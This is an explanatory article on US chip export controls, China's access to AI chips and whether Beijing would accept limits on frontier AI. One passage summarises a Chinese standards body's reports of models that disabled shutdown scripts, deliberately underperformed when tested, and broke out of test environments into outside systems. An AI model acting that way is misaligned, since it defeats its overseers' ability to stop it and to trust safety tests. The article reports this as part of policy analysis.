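# How United States chip export controls affect Beijing's willingness to restrain AI

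## What the United States restricts and what China can still obtain

US chip export controls require companies to get a government licence before supplying advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, to China and certain other destinations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It issued the first set in October 2022 and has widened them several times since. In January 2026 it partly relaxed the controls on one older generation of chips, and in November 2026 it extended them to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

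The controls bear on whether the United States and China could agree to slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some argue that the controls make Beijing more determined to race and make any slowdown look like surrender. Others argue that a chip shortage already slows Chinese developers and gives Beijing a reason to want limits on both countries. Both arguments depend on how short of chips China is, which depends on what Washington forbids, what it licenses and what Beijing allows to be imported.

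### Why advanced chips matter

Training a large AI model means setting its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that make it up. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and software measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Developers repeat this over trillions of pieces of text. Nearly all of the computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and AI chips can do many thousands of the individual multiplications at once. A frontier model is too big to train on one chip, so developers link thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. If the connections between them are slow, even fast chips can sit idle.

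Inference means running a finished model for its users. Producing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training does, but the total grows with the number of users and the length of the answers. The model writes piece by piece, and the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each piece, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Inference can also run on smaller groups of chips in scattered places. Training now includes a great deal of inference, because developers train models partly by having them attempt tasks and rewarding the good attempts. "Compute" refers to the processing power used for both.

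BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. Halving the bit length about doubles a chip's speed, so multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from getting twice the score merely for using less precise numbers.

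### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. Its test for chips combined arithmetic speed with the speed of the links between chips, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), 2023), published on 25 October 2023 and in force from 17 November, dropped the link-speed test. It also extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies abroad, such as the Singapore subsidiary of a firm with headquarters in Beijing. In a later notice, BIS said the 2022 and 2023 rules aimed to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to manufacture those "critical for military advantage".

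The Biden administration issued two more sets of rules in its final months. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment and extended them to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. In January 2025, the agency issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which set out the checks that contract chipmakers must make on their customers, and the far more ambitious *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

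This "Diffusion Rule" would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip licensing and controlled the weights of some advanced models. It never operated. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed it from the regulations only in November 2026. In between, exporters could not be sure which older requirements survived. BIS guidance issued on 31 May 2026 settled one of these questions by confirming that the 2023 license requirement for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad had stayed in force throughout (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026; *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau*, 2026).

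After the October 2023 rules, Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the new performance limit. Its TPP is about a seventh of the H100's, so it is weak for training, but its fast memory makes it decent for inference. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, which in practice stopped sales. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from H20 sales. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

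### The H200: licences and deliveries

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers, according to *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports* (2026). This was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory, though by late 2026 it was two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips.

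Until 15 January 2026, officials reviewed such applications under a "presumption of denial", which meant they normally refused them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published that day, introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter has to certify that the sale delays no American customer's order and that shipments of the product to China and Macau do not exceed 50% of those to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample of each shipment, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, the chips must enter the United States for testing before they go on to China, and the government collects a 25% tariff on entry.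 The change applied only to sites in China and Macau, so the presumption of denial remained for Chinese companies' data centres elsewhere.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records on 19 November 2026. *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* (Goel) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia H200s and equivalent AMD MI325Xs, out of 3.4 million for which the companies had applied. Tencent had permission for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. These add up to the 272,000 that *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* (Eastland and Ford) reports for the four together.

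US records label the AI chips approved for China "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In mid-July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible even as the list of licensed buyers grew. The first H200s to enter under Chinese import licences arrived in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

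By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 remained in Hong Kong because Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* attributes both figures to Reuters' unnamed sources. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so chips held there may already have met every American requirement and still be of little use to mainland data centres.

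Nvidia's accounts allow a partial check on the Reuters figure of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That sum covers the whole Hopper family of chips, including the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Even if all of it were for H200s, it would come to only $4,000 for each of the 600,000, and an H200 costs several times that. Either Nvidia recorded the sale of most of those chips in other quarters or not at all, or the Reuters figure is too high.

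On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecasts, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that China had by then largely refused delivery. At the end of November, American policy still permits the sales, but almost none take place. For most of 2026, Beijing restricted H200s more tightly than Washington did because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. US export controls therefore don't explain all of China's chip shortage.

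### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to use it through remote access, usually by paying to run it in another company's data centre. This became a large business after October 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose among the world's top importers of AI chips as data centres were built there to supply computing power to Chinese customers.

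The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts the practice in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Accounts of the rule give different dates because it has three. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated Sunday 15 November. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".) The Federal Register, the government's journal of rules, put the text on public display on 16 November and published it on 19 November. The rule took effect the same day it was published, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms.

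Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The same rule applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo. Officials will judge applications case by case, so press reports of a ban are overstated, but nobody yet knows how many licences officials will grant.

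The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s, at roughly 15,800 TPP each, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which takes the 750 figure from TechCrunch. It equals about 330 of a newer Nvidia chip with a TPP of around 36,000. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s, so the rule leaves room to rent a little over a third of that cluster. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and notes that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

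BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share their work as one system, so splitting a contract between sites does not avoid the licence requirement. The requirement also covers a non-Chinese customer who trains models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It applies to chips already installed as well. If a data centre in Johor later takes on Chinese customers and passes the threshold, its owner or operator must obtain authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

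One exemption covers commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which product or video to show a user next. It applies only to systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" existing content, and the exporter has to report the arrangement. A company such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, can use the exemption to keep renting foreign chips for ordering its video feeds, but not for a chatbot.

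Any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, whatever its purpose, because BIS sees a higher risk there that chips will end up with forbidden users. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities, although the rule's summary names only the other five countries.

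The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it had supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now says that, since 2023, the controls have covered cases in which a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's capacity. The law firm WilmerHale questions whether the agency has the statutory power for everything in the rule. A court could narrow the rule, and so could BIS after the public comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

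### What remains open to China

China's largest remaining source of AI chips is domestic. Huawei and other Chinese designers sell them, and James reports that domestic products now dominate the Chinese market. The controls on equipment and high-bandwidth memory are meant to limit the supply of these chips, and the November rule adds pressure on designers that rely on foreign factories. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that a Chinese company that has Samsung or TSMC make an advanced chip now needs an American licence to receive it.

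Chinese companies also keep the chips they bought lawfully before each restriction took effect: the A800s and H800s of 2022 and 2023, the H20s, and the H200s that reached them. Old chips still work and remain useful for inference after they are no longer competitive for training. Smugglers also bring in controlled hardware, in quantities that outsiders can only estimate. Companies can still rent chips below the threshold, under licence or for recommender systems, although lease cancellations began within days of the rule.

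A single company's 10,000 H200s come to about 158 million TPP, thirteen times the remote-access threshold. If the figure of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is right, those chips provide sixty times as much. A decision by Beijing alone could expand this source faster than any other in this list.

### Who decides and speaks in Beijing

"Beijing" refers here to several bodies. The Communist Party leadership, led by Xi Jinping, sets policy on technological self-reliance and relations with Washington. Xi has dealt directly with Trump on chips, and the opening of H200 sales to China followed a meeting between the two in 2025. The Ministry of Commerce runs China's own export controls and responds to American trade measures. It promised unspecified countermeasures to the November rule. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs conducts diplomacy on AI and comments almost daily on American policy. The Cyberspace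 Administration of China regulates AI services at home and is also the office of a Party commission, which gives it more weight than an ordinary regulator. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, two weeks after Washington had agreed to let the chip be sold again.

It is harder to tell who in Beijing decided to hold back the H200s. Republic World attributes the decision only to Beijing, without naming a ministry or citing a published order. China's most consequential act on chips in 2026 thus came with no official explanation, and its motive has to be inferred from what the authorities let through the border.

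## Chosen, forced and negotiated restraint

A chip shortage can slow a country's AI developers even if nobody there wants them to slow down. A delay in Chinese models is therefore not, by itself, evidence either way about whether Beijing would accept a limit on them.

Restraint is forced when a country develops AI more slowly because it lacks the means to go faster. It is chosen when the country has the means to develop a capability but holds back, and negotiated when it holds back on condition that a rival does the same. "Appetite for restraint" means willingness to accept a limit one could otherwise exceed, so only chosen and negotiated restraint are evidence of it.

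The argument that US chip controls push Beijing to race is about Beijing's willingness to restrain AI, while the argument that a chip shortage favours restraint is only partly about willingness. Proof that Chinese developers are short of chips supports the claim that they are restrained, but does not show whether Beijing wants a deal.

### The removal test

Restraint by a developer or the state is forced if it would end once the chip controls were lifted. Restraint that would outlast the controls is either chosen or negotiated. Negotiated restraint would end if the rival stopped holding back, while chosen restraint would continue.

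When a developer delays a model because it lacks chips, as Tencent has done, its restraint is forced, since it would go ahead if it had them.

When a developer withholds a model after a safety test, the restraint is chosen. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software and that it would not release the model publicly. Going by the reasons Anthropic gave, more chips would not have changed the decision, and no rival had promised anything in return. But Anthropic had already built the model, and it let selected organisations use it to strengthen their own systems. Limiting release is still restraint, but unlike limiting development, it leaves the capability in existence.

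If a developer or a state accepts a limit only while its rival observes it, that limit would survive the end of the export controls but not a breach by the rival. Anthropic's safety policy, revised in 2026, is an example of one organisation combining limits it accepts alone with limits that depend on others. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now lists what it will do alone separately from what it would like everyone to be required to do. It has not committed to following the second, stricter list if others don't.

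Real cases often mix these kinds of restraint. Suppose a Chinese developer has enough chips for a training run of a certain size and promises never to attempt one ten times larger. While the controls last, the developer gives up nothing by promising this, because it could not attempt the larger run anyway. The promise shows willingness to restrain AI only if the developer would still keep it once it had enough chips for the larger run. The same is true when a government offers to accept a limit far above anything its companies can reach.

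Whether restraint is chosen or forced can also differ between a company and its government. Washington ran a partial version of the removal test when it licensed hundreds of thousands of H200 chips for Chinese buyers, and Beijing then kept most of them out. That looks like chosen restraint, since Beijing turned down computing power it could have had. But if the motive was self-reliance, Beijing was giving up some computing power now for a more secure supply later, and slower AI development was a side effect of limiting imports. For the companies that wanted the chips, Beijing's refusal was as much a constraint as an American one would have been.

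### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The clearest joint commitment on AI by the American and Chinese leaders dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This may not be a case of negotiated restraint, so it does not prove that Beijing will accept mutual limits on AI while chip controls are in force.

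MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) read the statement differently in their Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They write that it was not a formal agreement and that neither government's policy depended on the other's accepting the same constraint. The two sides negotiated the timing and context of the announcement. Each had its own reasons, perhaps similar ones, for keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons.

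If that is right, the statement records two cases of chosen restraint, announced together. Both pass the removal test easily, because more chips would give neither leader a reason to hand the decision to a machine. For the same reason, the statement is weak evidence that either government is willing to limit frontier AI. Both ruled out one use of the technology, which neither is known to have wanted, and remained free to build models as capable as they liked.

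The Brookings reading rests on an inference about motives, and it may separate chosen from negotiated restraint too sharply. A government that believed its rival was automating nuclear launch might feel pressure to do the same to respond fast enough. A public statement from the rival that it was not doing so would make the government's own restraint easier to keep up, even without a bargain. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, makes a similar point about AI safety in general. Leaders who cannot see what the other side is doing on safety "will understandably assume the worst", he writes in a passage quoted in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). Chosen restraint can therefore depend on what a government believes about its rival, though not on a promise from it.

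In their Brookings proposal, MacCarthy and Schonander want the official AI dialogue agreed in May 2026 to follow the 2024 pattern, which they describe with Sheehan's word "parallel". Each side would share its methods for testing models and reducing risks, and neither would adopt a measure only because the other had. MacCarthy and Schonander also quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants negotiated restraint, with agreements that would "place some constraints on China's development of AI" along with modest ones on American capabilities. They ask for less than McGuire does, and a dialogue could succeed on their terms without either country slowing down.

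### What Beijing says about losing control of AI

China's fullest official account of AI risk is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, drafted it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China and published it on 14 September 2026, after earlier versions in 2024 and 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies growing concern about loss of control in the 2025 version.

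In the preface to the new version, TC260 writes that AI has begun to show signs of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to improve AI systems and progress compounds. It adds that whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control "demands attention and vigilance", as translated in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. American executives had cited the same danger days earlier when they called for slower development, a call that Chinese state media rejected as self-serving.

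TC260 describes reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to finish a task, deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, or broke out of their test environments and intruded into real outside systems to improve their scores. The committee warns that such behaviour could defeat human intervention and make safety tests unreliable. American safety researchers worry about the same problems, so awareness does not explain the gap between the two countries. Brian Tse, founder of the research group Concordia AI, attributes the difference to "how risks are framed and prioritised" in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

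In its framework, TC260 gives development and security equal weight, but calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority". It says regulators should be tolerant of research and use "sandboxes", supervised settings in which companies can try new products with some room for error. It also says that regulators should act promptly against risks to the public, national security and human survival, and that AI must always remain under human control. For catastrophic risks, the committee proposes to study principles that countries could agree on.

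None of these principles sets a limit on AI capability. The closest is the grading of risks, which depends on how intelligent a system is and on where and how widely people use it. A regulator could base a capability limit on this grading, but currently a higher grade calls for matching countermeasures without requiring developers to stop.

Accounts of the framework's more practical parts also describe risk management, and a company could meet all the requirements they mention while still training the most powerful model its chips allowed. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, reports five grades of risk and a set of rules for agents, the AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Each agent should have an identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve its high-risk actions. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a summary on the state radio's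 website, 央广网, cites an official at a state research institute who says that companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and regulators' spot checks will work together.

A company could also ignore the framework without breaking the law. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese scholar of AI law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that it is "not mandatory" but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. Chinese regulators are powerful, so companies can have strong reason to follow it anyway.

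Under supply-chain safety, TC260's list of risks includes the danger that "individual countries" will use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software, tools and services. It does not name the United States, but the description fits. Officially, then, the American controls are an AI safety risk, and a secure supply of chips is part of the remedy. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing sees any safety benefit in its own chip shortage. It also means that a Chinese official can sincerely promise to improve "AI safety" and mean, among other things, getting more compute.

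Other Chinese rules have more force than the framework. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on agents that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that under the policy developers must get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over decisions. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse says would be the world's first. Such a standard could delay or block a product, which would be chosen restraint by the state. The May policy, however, governs how agents behave after they are built.

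Thorbecke reports that in July 2026 Xi said the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control", and in the same remarks opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others". Xi did not say how to keep AI under human control. His statement could mean that nobody should build a system that people cannot control, which would be a serious limit, but it could equally mean that developers should build whatever they like and add better controls. He also did not say who would decide whether a system was controllable, or what should happen if it was not. Thorbecke links the rest of his remarks to Beijing's fear that Washington will use AI safety to justify restrictions, as it has used national security.

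The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong*, is similarly ambiguous. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing. In general use it can mean that a machine fails to work as people intend, or that people lose the ability to direct it. An agent that deletes the wrong files fits the first meaning, and a system that nobody can shut down fits both. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called in September for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", but he did not say which meaning he intended. Better engineering may be enough to keep an agent from deleting the wrong files, but only the danger of a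 system that nobody can shut down gives a government much reason to stop developing more capable models.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. It is a network of existing institutions, with Tsinghua University at its centre. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found that its main job was to represent China abroad. Some of its members tested models, but the association itself did not, and it placed no binding safety requirements on developers. The researchers believe that several of its leading figures are genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government may have backed them largely to gain a place in international discussions. As of mid-2025, the association made Beijing more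 likely to listen to people who favour restraint, but gave them no power to impose it.

All these texts and bodies treat AI as dangerous but governable. None of them caps what a developer may build, so Beijing's official language, though sometimes alarming, can't show that it would give up a capability it could attain. The United States has no uniform federal limits either.

### Signs of a growing or shrinking appetite

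A rise in China's chip supply would give the best evidence of whether its restraint is chosen or forced. Supply could rise if Beijing let in the H200s held in Hong Kong, Washington loosened the controls, or Chinese factories produced more chips. If developers then spent all the new compute on larger models and regulators added no limits, the earlier slowness was forced. If a developer or regulator instead left some of the new capacity unused because of a safety test result, that would show an appetite for restraint in the strict sense.

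China's domestic rules are a way to judge Beijing's willingness to restrain AI without relying on evidence about chips. If the mandatory agent standard made release conditional on passing a test of dangerous capabilities, that would suggest growing willingness. The evidence would be stronger if regulators then blocked a leading Chinese model on those grounds, but blocking one for its political content would not count. If officials dropped the standard or made it voluntary to help companies compete, that would suggest declining willingness, as would a retreat from publishing test results. Publication is already limited. Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluations alongside any release over the past year, according to Thorbecke.

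In talks with Washington, Beijing would show willingness to restrain AI by proposing or accepting a specific limit that its developers could otherwise exceed, with some means of checking compliance. A promise to keep AI under human control would add little to what Xi has already said, and a ceiling that Chinese developers couldn't reach anyway wouldn't restrain them. Withdrawing an offer of a specific, checkable limit would be clearer evidence of declining willingness than cancelling a meeting, which may be only a bargaining move.

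Changes in official wording are weaker evidence, though they are easy to follow because TC260 has revised its framework every September. A change would be meaningful if it turned "attention and vigilance" towards recursive self-improvement into a duty to stop at a defined point, or if it meant innovation was no longer the first priority.

A clear change in Beijing's willingness to restrain AI would not by itself show that chip controls had caused it. A serious accident could also change Beijing's view, and TC260 already cites models that broke out of their test environments. An argument for or against the controls needs evidence that Beijing's willingness changed after the rules were tightened or loosened, and some sign, in what officials say or do, that the two are connected.

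## The argument that controls harden China's race incentives

According to the hardening argument, chip controls make Beijing more determined to race and less willing to accept limits on AI. The argument has four premises: Chinese leaders see the controls as containment, an attempt to keep China weak; this belief makes it more important to them that China produces its own chips and catches up with American AI; the resulting effort speeds up the development of Chinese frontier models; and people take less care when they are in a hurry.

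The controls could make an agreement less likely even if they don't speed up Chinese AI, because leaders who feel contained and want to catch up may refuse limits. The further claim that the controls make Chinese AI more dangerous depends on all four premises.

Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes the American controls and China's response as a "snowball effect" in which Washington takes harsher measures to throttle Chinese AI and "a cornered China" looks for leverage over the United States, possibly around Taiwan.

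This reasoning relies on the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. When one state acts to protect itself, it often makes another less safe. The other state responds, the first feels less safe in turn, and both can end up worse off even though neither meant to attack. Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and when protective steps look the same as hostile ones.

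Protective and hostile steps are hard to tell apart when they involve chips, because the same processors can serve an army or a shopping site. A control wide enough to keep them from the Chinese military also holds back Chinese business, and Beijing cannot tell from the text of the rule which effect Washington wanted more. Advanced AI might also favour the attacker. Some writers expect that the first country to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could dominate all the others. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that this possibility alone could set off an intense security dilemma between the United States and China. They add that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", so American policy could still avoid the danger they describe.

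### Whether Beijing sees containment

The most detailed recent statement by a Chinese security official is a 13 September 2026 article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine published by the Cyberspace Administration of China. Chen calls AI the main arena of technological competition and a new arena for "strategic rivalry among major powers" (translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*).

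Chen lists other countries' monopoly of AI among six risks the technology poses to China. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* quotes the passage. Chen writes that certain countries, in the name of national security, use their lead in algorithms and computing power to stop others from importing advanced equipment and improving their own technology. He says their methods include technology controls and "entity lists", the American term for lists of foreign organisations that suppliers need a licence to deal with. He does not name the United States in this passage, but it fits the description best.

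Accounts differ on whether Chen's article tied the chip controls to the call for slower AI development that the head of Anthropic had made the day before. The Insider, relaying The Washington Post, reports that Chen linked the two directly. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that Chen did not mention the call. Bloomberg is more likely to be right, since a minister's signed article in an official magazine was probably finished before the call came out, and the passage that HK01 quotes is about access to technology in general.

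Official complaints are weak evidence of what leaders believe. A Chinese minister has reason to accuse Washington of containment whether or not he believes it, because the charge puts Washington on the defensive and justifies spending at home. The Ministry of Commerce was more restrained about the November 2026 rule on remote access. According to Global Times's summary of its statement, the ministry objected that the rule interfered in normal trade and disrupted semiconductor supply chains.

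The containment reading does have some basis in American statements, however. In September 2022, three weeks before the first controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, which is a broader aim than denying chips to China's military. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the October 2022 rules were part of a strategy to slow China's progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a similar account, in which some Biden administration officials had come to believe that whichever country reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage. The article draws on *When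 the chips are down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim on how technology companies used the idea of a race with China to promote policies including export controls.

If Washington did want to slow Chinese AI, Beijing is right to see the controls as more than protective, and American assurances of good intentions will do little to calm it. Selling more chips might not help either. David Sacks, who was the White House adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the idea was to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted" to American technology. A Chinese official who heard this could see chip sales, like the refusal to sell, as an attempt to control China.

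### Self-reliance before and after October 2022

China's leaders wanted their own chip industry long before the controls. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014. In 2015 it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that aimed to have domestic suppliers provide 70% of core components and materials by 2025. China fell far short of that target for chips. The government also promised to develop chip design tools, key manufacturing equipment and advanced production processes in its Five-Year Plan for 2021–2025, which is quoted by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank that supports the controls.

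This history supports the main objection to the hardening argument. If Beijing had already chosen self-reliance, the controls did not cause that choice and lifting them would not undo it. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, makes this objection in a November 2026 Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. He says the Chinese have already decided to "steal the technology or build the technology, or both".

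The dates support the objection less than they seem to, because American pressure on Chinese technology companies began before October 2022. In 2018 Washington briefly cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers, which almost ruined it, and in 2019 and 2020 it did lasting damage to Huawei's chip supply. Plans made after 2018 may therefore be responses to American controls. Only the 2014 fund and Made in China 2025 clearly show what Beijing wanted before the controls.

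The size of the state chip fund is a rough measure of whether the effort grew. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in its second, in 2019, and 344 billion in its third, in 2024. The third round, the only one since October 2022, was about as large as the first two combined. But the second round was already 47% larger than the first, and the same growth rate would have brought the third to 300 billion. Most of the increase could have happened without the 2022 controls, and three rounds are too few to establish a trend.

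The fund may also be moving beyond chips. In May 2026, *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly Chinese technology news digest from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, carried an unconfirmed report that the fund planned to lead an investment in DeepSeek at a $45 billion valuation. If the report is true, money meant for chip independence would go directly to one of China's leading model developers.

Xi Jinping's language stayed close to the older plans. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that China should mobilise resources nationwide for AI, uphold "self-reliance and self-strengthening" and put applications first, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). Chen repeated all three points in his article. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he also called for more research on computing chips.

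Beijing has shown its commitment more convincingly by turning down Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell. When the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over the H20 in the summer of 2025, UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, predicted that officials would ban such chips from government and defence purchases. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and in November the authorities reportedly barred foreign AI chips from data centres built with state money. In 2026 Beijing kept out most of the H200s that Washington had licensed. These decisions deprived Chinese companies of computing power they wanted, so they are better evidence of Beijing's priorities than speeches are.

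Defenders of the hardening argument can reply that a state goal achieves little while companies ignore it. Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's chips, which were faster and ran almost all AI software. As long as they could buy them, Huawei had few of the demanding customers a chip designer needs to pay for its next product and find faults in its software. The controls gave companies a commercial reason to do what the government had been asking for. A company with money but no reliable foreign supplier is a good customer for Huawei. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the company's problem but "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were, according to IT Brief New Zealand's report on a debate at Johns Hopkins University.

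For a long time, the top Chinese developers kept using Nvidia hardware for their main models despite the government's urging, often by renting it in Malaysia or Indonesia, according to the Wall Street Journal report. The November 2026 rule threatens those rentals. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, says in the report that tighter restrictions could lead Chinese technology companies to take chip development more seriously, though she expects results to "take a while". Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Global Times that Nvidia's decision to stop shipping H200s could speed up the move to domestic chips if the halt is long.

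The reply makes it plausible that the controls pushed China further in a direction it had already chosen, but lifting them would not necessarily reverse that effect. Since 2025 Beijing's own restrictions have been steering companies to domestic suppliers, and those restrictions would remain. After Washington's reversals over the H20 that year, a Chinese official could also reasonably expect any new permission to be temporary.

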